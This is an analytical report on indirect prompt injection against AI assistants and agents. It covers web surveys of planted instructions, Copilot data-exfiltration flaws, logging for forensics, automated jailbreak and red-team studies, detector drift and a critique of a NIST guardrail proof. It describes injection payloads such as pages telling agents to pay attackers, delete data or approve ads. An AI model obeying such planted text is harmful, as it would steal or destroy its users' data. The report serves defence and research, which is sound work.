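Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. Its software looked for known phrases, Gemini classified each match by purpose, and people checked the results. They found pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

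Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. The figure is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the counts behind it, and a rise from 25 injections to 33 would also be 32%. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, but only one page in 124,000 had an injection, and most of those were harmless.

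Security vendors describe the situation in stronger terms. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, wrote in March 2026 that attackers were actively weaponising indirect injection. Its best example is a page advertising military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments, which contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Somebody had put considerable effort into making money from the page, so it was not a prank or an experiment. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an ad checker in use.

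The other cases are more mixed. One page told agents to pay $5,000 into an attacker's account, and another told them to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 graded each case's severity by what the page's author intended, not by what happened, so an instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent obeyed it.

Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data. The closest category in the count by Khodayari and colleagues made up about 1%. The two teams may have drawn on very different pages. Unit 42 does not state how many pages it searched, so its percentages cannot be used to calculate prevalence. It also gives two figures for attempts to get past content moderation, 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart. The 9.5% is probably right, since the chart's shares add up to about 100% only if it replaces the 5.5%.

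Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified examples, including attempts to commit financial fraud and to steal the keys that give programs access to online services. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products. Their examples are useful evidence of what some attackers want, but ten or twelve selected cases cannot show how common these attacks are.

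### What a company has to record

Web searches find attack text but cannot show what happened inside a company that read it. Suppose the March figures go to an unknown address instead of the auditor. To find out why, the company needs records of at least four things:

- the employee's request and the system prompt in force at the time
- every message, file or page that a tool returned, with its source
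- every tool call, with its recipient and contents, including failed calls
- every detector verdict, and what the software did about it

Investigators need more than a log of what employees typed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's page on Reprompt, another Copilot attack, the attacker's server sent its commands after an initial prompt. An investigator could not tell from that first prompt what data the attacker took, and security tools on the user's computer could not detect the theft.

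Ordinary security tools can also miss these attacks because the links may look legitimate. SearchLeak's links pointed to genuine Microsoft addresses, so filters that look for suspicious sites were less likely to flag them. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* advises companies to monitor Copilot's activity instead, including the searches it generates and its access to company data through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach that data.

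Investigators then have to use the records to trace an action to the text that caused it, which is harder. If the assistant read 40 messages before it sent the figures, any of them could be the cause. Labels like those in FIDES, which record where each value came from, would narrow the search. Without labels, investigators could use the idea behind MELON and replay the step with one message left out at a time. If the assistant sends the figures to the stranger in nine of ten replays with a certain message and in none without it, that message is very probably the cause. This works only if the company kept the full token sequence and can still run the same version of the model.

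The log is a second copy of the company's confidential mail, and a thief who gained access to it could read that mail without deceiving the assistant. The company therefore has to delete old entries and limit who can read the log, but deleting entries too soon may destroy the evidence of an attack that nobody noticed for months.

Someone also has to act on the evidence in the records. That person needs the authority to stop the assistant, warn customers and withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail, and needs few enough alerts to take each one seriously. In the hypothetical inbox described earlier, only about one alert in 123 was a real attack, and few people would take every alert seriously at that rate.

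Companies that buy an assistant as a service depend on the vendor for much of their response to attacks. Microsoft's fixes reached every Copilot customer without the customers doing anything, which is an advantage over software that each company must patch itself. But only Microsoft can search all of the service's internal records, and customers see only those it makes available.

A company can check in an afternoon whether it could investigate a theft. It can pick an email that the assistant sent last week and try to list everything the model had read at that moment. If nobody can produce the list, the company could not investigate a theft, regardless of its monitoring policy.

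### Few confirmed losses

Sceptics can make a good case from this evidence. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in a very widely used product, yet neither Microsoft nor the finders of EchoLeak and ReLeak knew of any customer who lost data through them. Most of the injections on the web are pranks or protests. Criminals do attack agents, but most of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected delivered ordinary malware. Criminals may see no need for prompt injection while simpler methods work.

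A common argument is that nobody would notice a zero-click attack. The victim doesn't click a strange link that she might remember later. The attacker never logs in to her account, so there is no login from an unfamiliar country. The assistant uses its own permissions to read files that it reads every day.

A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that few have succeeded if successful attacks are likely to be noticed. If each successful attack has an independent chance d of being noticed, the probability that all n go unnoticed is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 5%, 60 successful attacks would have less than a 5% chance of all going unnoticed. With d at 1%, it would take about 300 for the chance to fall that low. Poor logging can therefore hide dozens or even hundreds of successful attacks, but it would have to be extremely poor to hide many thousands.

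The chances are not really independent. One search of a vendor's records could reveal every use of a known flaw, and if those records don't exist, searching won't help. Microsoft's statement that attackers reached no data through EchoLeak therefore deserves more weight than Cato's remark that it knew of no affected customers. Microsoft runs the service, while Cato could not inspect other companies' systems. However, Microsoft also has a stronger motive to reassure people.

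The web searches are the best evidence for the sceptics because they don't depend on victims noticing an attack. If criminals were widely using web pages to steal data through agents, Khodayari and colleagues should have found more than 13 attempts, even with a search that misses carefully worded ones. Google says this may change. Agents used to be poor targets because they often could not carry out a malicious action reliably, but they are becoming more capable, and automation is making attacks cheaper.

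Neither search covers email, however, which is probably how an attacker would target a particular company. A criminal who wants one firm's invoices has no reason to put instructions on a public page where researchers could find them. Outsiders cannot search private mailboxes, so a comparable count would have to come from email providers, above all Google and Microsoft.

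## Why attacks change faster than defences

Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak in May 2025, and by the end of 2026 the researchers who had discovered it had found three more ways to steal data through Copilot without the user clicking anything. Vendors also patch ordinary software repeatedly, but engineers eventually found repairs for some entire classes of flaw, the best known being SQL injection.

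### No boundary between instructions and data

Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A parameterised query gives the database a command with a placeholder for the name, instead of pasting in what the visitor typed. The database works out the command's structure from this and treats the name only as a value to look for. If the visitor typed a complete SQL command, the database would search for a customer with that name and find none.

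The repair for SQL injection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also works against injections nobody has thought of yet. David C gives a similar example from hardware, where some ARM processors tag areas of memory with their purpose and enforce the tags.

A language model never fixes the structure of a command in this way. Applications mark in the token sequence where the system prompt, the user's request and the tool output begin, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that nothing in the model's architecture separates these parts. *AutoPI* cites research in which a model internally represented some injected text as if the user had written it, even when the text was between the markers for tool output. This misattribution predicted whether an attack would succeed.

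David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, such as an assistant that forwards a file when a stranger emails it instructions to do so. Developers can remove the confusion from ordinary software, but he thinks they can only make it less likely and less damaging in a language model.

Fixes to a model or detector tend to cover only attacks that resemble known ones, and an attacker can switch to another kind in minutes. The attacker in *AutoPI* works through a list of 34 techniques for constructing a prompt injection, and over 90% of them succeeded at least once against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. If the developer trained that model to resist one technique and the training did not carry over to others, about thirty would still work.

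The history of SQL injection shows that progress can be slow even when a complete repair exists. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Defences can also improve without a complete repair. Developers have cut attack success rates sharply by training their models, and CaMeL enforces a boundary in ordinary code outside the model. David C recommends limits of that kind, and his warning is aimed at people who expect a fix inside the model.

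### One success is enough

The stranger needs one email to work, while the company has to handle all its mail correctly. He can also choose his technique. If R(c) is the share of scenarios in which a model withstands attacks that use technique c, the figure that matters against a well-informed attacker is the lowest R(c) of all. A test that leaves out some techniques can only overestimate it:

lowest R(c) among the techniques tested ≥ lowest R(c) among all techniques

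*AutoPI* quotes results for Gemini 3.8 Flash that show how large the error can be. After 150 attempts, the model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique. The general attacker evidently had not used that technique to its full effect.

An attacker loses almost nothing when an email fails, but a company that responds to a new attack by lowering its detector's threshold affects all its mail. For an inbox that receives 99,990 harmless messages and ten attacks a day, raising the false-positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point would add about 100 false alarms a day. These would continue even on days with no attacks.

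Defences may also reduce how often attacks succeed without removing many of the underlying vulnerabilities. *AutoPI* cites ASPIRE, a study that counted the different vulnerabilities an automated search could find. MELON removed 18.8% of them, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most, but none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked. A company that looked only at the success rate would overestimate its progress.

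A common objection is that these tests make attacking look too easy, which is a good reason not to treat laboratory success rates as forecasts. A real attacker rarely knows how the assistant works, and every failure gives the company a chance to notice him, as *AutoPI* concedes. The vendor can also protect every customer with one fix on its servers. The objection is weaker for a company whose assistant leaves no usable record of failed attempts, because nobody there would notice them.

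### Automated attackers

Attackers used to need time and skill to reword an attack by hand. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions and had them try, without further help, to get nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. The attacking models got fully harmful answers to 68 of the requests (97.14%).

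That figure counts a request if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced such an answer, so it is a poor guide to any one model. Claude 4 Sonnet gave fully harmful answers to two of the 70 requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. The attackers varied as much. Qwen3 235B succeeded with only nine requests, largely because it kept revealing its plan to the target. No target fully answered more than three requests when asked directly, so the conversations clearly led to the higher counts.

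*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Attackers that scored higher on a test of general knowledge and reasoning succeeded more often, and success fell steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Before testing, the researchers used about 1,500 examples to remove the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part, and anyone can do the same to an open-weight model.

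If the pattern holds, an application can become less secure even if nobody changes it. A company that keeps the same model for three years will face attackers whose open-weight models have improved in that time. By the same reasoning, human attackers should find each new generation of models harder to jailbreak.

But the pattern has exceptions. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of their main fit because these models were far more robust than their scores predicted. UK AISI found that ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Careful safety work can evidently outweigh a gap in ability.

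Both studies of models used as attackers concern jailbreaks. For indirect prompt injection, Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write and revise attacks for 80 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo. These attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time against an agent built on a small open-weight model, but only about 5% of the time against one built on GPT-5. They also report that at least one of four attempts against GPT-5 worked in 30% of cases. The 5% and 30% figures must be based on different ways of counting attempts, since four attempts that each succeed 5% of the time can succeed in at most 20% of cases.

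In one study, attacks developed on small open-weight models did not work on GPT-5. Attackers therefore can't always prepare on a free model before attacking an expensive one, and sometimes have to practise on something close to the target.

Newer attacks keep finding weaknesses that older ones missed. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tested a version of MetaSecAlign that stopped every template attack in the comparison, but an attacker trained by trial and error succeeded against it in 21.88% of cases. Nasr and colleagues' search attack, described earlier, had a 96% success rate against a MetaSecAlign model on their own scenarios, so 21.88% may greatly understate the risk.

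These attacks are cheap. An *AutoPI* attempt uses 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rival methods once their training is included. If a processor rents for $3 an hour, a thousand *AutoPI* attempts would cost 50 cents. Someone attacking a commercial model would also have to pay for its answers.

Defenders can automate too, and they have more money. They can attack their own product as often as they like without being blocked, and use what they find to train it. OpenAI credits GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained on a scale few criminals could afford, with a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. The reduction is relative to GPT-5.5, the company's leading model only four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026).

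If a defence makes each attempt a sixth as likely to succeed, an attacker can roughly restore his chances by making six times as many. The extra attempts matter little to someone who can practise on a private copy at 50 cents per thousand, but they matter much more to someone who must send every attempt to the victim's inbox, where 60-odd messages are easier to notice than ten.

Like the attack tools in the *PIPETTE* study, GPT-Red could settle on a narrow range of attacks. According to *AutoPI*, this happened when OpenAI trained it against a single defending model, which is presumably why the company uses a varied group of models.

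### New places to attack

A detector learns from examples, and a new product feature has none when it launches. OpenAI said in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the Atlas browser agent's usefulness also made it a more valuable target. The agent reads web pages and can click and type as its user would. A detector trained on chat prompts has seen few of the page layouts, forms and comment sections that such an agent reads, and Liu's results suggest it would do badly on them.

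An assistant with long-term memory may act in June on a false entry that someone planted in March, and a detector that scores each email separately cannot connect the two events. The owner of a tool server can also change it after a company has tested it, and one agent's output can become another's instructions.

Harmless examples are just as scarce at launch. Without them, the developer can't measure how often the detector would interrupt normal work, so it can't choose a sensible threshold.

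*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study in which putting a model inside a coding agent raised the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 1.6 on average. The rate reached about 75% for projects with several files. This suggests that training a model to refuse in conversation protects it less well when it works as an agent. The study does not show how long defences take to catch up.

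The evidence that companies deploy too early is mostly opinion. Poireault reports Ariel Fogel's view that most organisations introduce agents faster than they can govern them, but gives no figure. *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, published by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reports that the share of organisations that feel well equipped against AI threats fell by 13 percentage points to 51%. Some respondents may feel less prepared because they have learned more about the problem, even if their defences are no worse. Cobalt also found that 44% of reported AI security incidents came from staff using tools without approval. Companies cannot screen the input of tools they don't know about.

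Developers can create examples of attacks themselves instead of waiting for criminals to supply them. OpenAI says its automated attacker finds and helps fix weaknesses in Atlas before anyone exploits them, and Anthropic generates training examples from a written description of a threat. Permission limits require no examples. A developer could also delay a feature until it has enough test data, but a competitor might then launch first.

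### From report to repair

Suppose a researcher tells a vendor about an email that gets past the assistant's detector. The repair might go like this:

1. **Report.** The vendor's staff reproduce the attack, which may take many tries.
2. **Collection.** One example is too few to learn from, so they search the logs for similar messages and write variations.
3. **Labelling.** People decide which messages are attacks and add harmless ones that look similar.
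4. **Retraining.** The detector learns from the old and new examples together.
5. **Threshold testing.** Staff check that the new version still catches old attacks and doesn't raise too many false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 independent harmless messages without a single false alarm.
6. **Rollout.** The vendor can update its own servers at once, but customers who run the detector themselves have to install the new version.

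For EchoLeak, the process took about four months.

Retraining a model against some attacks can also make it more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on additional attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic similarly found that training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool output made them more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in. Testing only the newly reported attack would have missed both problems.

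*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for new prompts reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels. For gradual changes, a vendor could apparently skip the manual labelling in step 3.

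The detector is trained on its own labels, so if it labels a new kind of attack as harmless, its next version learns the same mistake. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that self-labelling fails on completely new attacks, so they built a second check. It combines a suspicious prompt with known harmful questions and tests whether a model answers them. This check missed more jailbreaks overall than the first method but caught some new kinds that the first method missed.

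The study's results are close to a best case for defenders. The jailbreaks were single messages written by people, and the study assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. An attacker who knew that the detector trained on its own labels could try to feed it misleading examples.

Penetration tests show how slow repairs can be. In these tests, specialists attack a customer's system with permission and report what they find. The table gives Cobalt's 2025 and 2026 figures for serious flaws in AI applications.

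| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI flaws fixed | 21% | 38.4% |
| Comparison figure | 69% (all tests) | 77.3% (programming interfaces) |
| Typical time to fix | 19 days | 36 days |

Cobalt says the longer repair time reflects progress, because companies fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and have now started on harder ones. This is plausible because the share of flaws fixed nearly doubled, but Cobalt gives no breakdown by difficulty. The repair times also exclude flaws that remain open, which are more than half of the serious AI flaws.

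These figures cover repairs of other flaws as well as prompt injection, which made up 37.6% of Cobalt's AI findings. Some of the other findings were closer to conventional flaws, such as passing a model's output to other software without checking it. Cobalt's customers may not be typical, and the company has an interest in making the problem look urgent. It writes that two serious flaws stay open for each one fixed, but its own figures give 1.6.

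Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, told SecurityBrief UK that many AI flaws stay open because they lie in the model, which the customer cannot change. This probably explains much of the delay, but companies can still restrict what the model can do. Some delays also have more ordinary causes. Cobalt found that the fastest organisations fixed high-risk findings in ten days and the slowest in 249. Among security leaders, 57% believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the staff who do the work said the same.

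### NIST's case for continuous updates

NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from June 2026, announces a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so defenders can never finish their work. The announcement describes a journal article by a NIST scientist and is not a NIST standard. The article draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

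Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, the preprint of the article, argues in four steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Only a finite number of programs have a length of n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So there are forbidden prompts that only programs longer than n can output.
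3. Suppose a checker could prove this about some prompt x. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found that one, and output x. The length of this program grows only with log₂ n, so for large n it is shorter than n.
4. A program shorter than n would then output x, which contradicts what the checker proved. The checker therefore cannot prove any such statement, although some of them are true.

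This is a known argument from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but Vassilev's conclusion about guardrails does not follow from it. The checker cannot prove a statement about the length of programs that output x, but a guardrail can block x without knowing this. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt is finite, and no adversarial prompt gets past it. Such a filter would be useless, but the proof doesn't address whether a filter can block every harmful prompt and still let harmless ones through, because it doesn't involve harmless prompts.

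NIST recommends red-teaming constantly to find new attacks before attackers do, updating guardrails continuously, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev notes that his theorem gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and that each update may stop prompts that worked before. NIST's advice does not depend on the proof, and the results of adaptive attacks and the repeated flaws in Copilot support it much better than the theorem does.

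Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Developers can measure progress towards that in dollars, as FAR.AI did for jailbreaks. But a thief who expects to divert a $200,000 payment could afford to spend tens of thousands of dollars on the attack. Developers therefore have to weigh the cost of an attack against the value of what the assistant can give away, and automated attackers will probably keep lowering that cost.

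### Where the gap is narrowing

Some leading models have become much harder to jailbreak, as tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed. The gap between attacks and defences has probably narrowed most where a well-funded developer controls the model, sees the traffic and makes a special effort against one danger. It is more likely to be widening at companies that connect an older or cheaper model to new tools and have nobody to update the detector.

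With more effort, companies can make repairs faster, prepare examples for new features before launch and make automated attacks harder. Cobalt's gap between ten and 249 days suggests that many companies could improve a great deal without new research. Better detectors make each message less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. To reduce what the attacker gains from that success, the company has to change what the assistant can do after reading a stranger's message.

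Parameterised queries spread slowly even though websites lost nothing useful by adopting them. Agents with CaMeL, the equivalent defence, complete fewer tasks, so a company that adopts CaMeL gives up some of the work it bought the agent to do.
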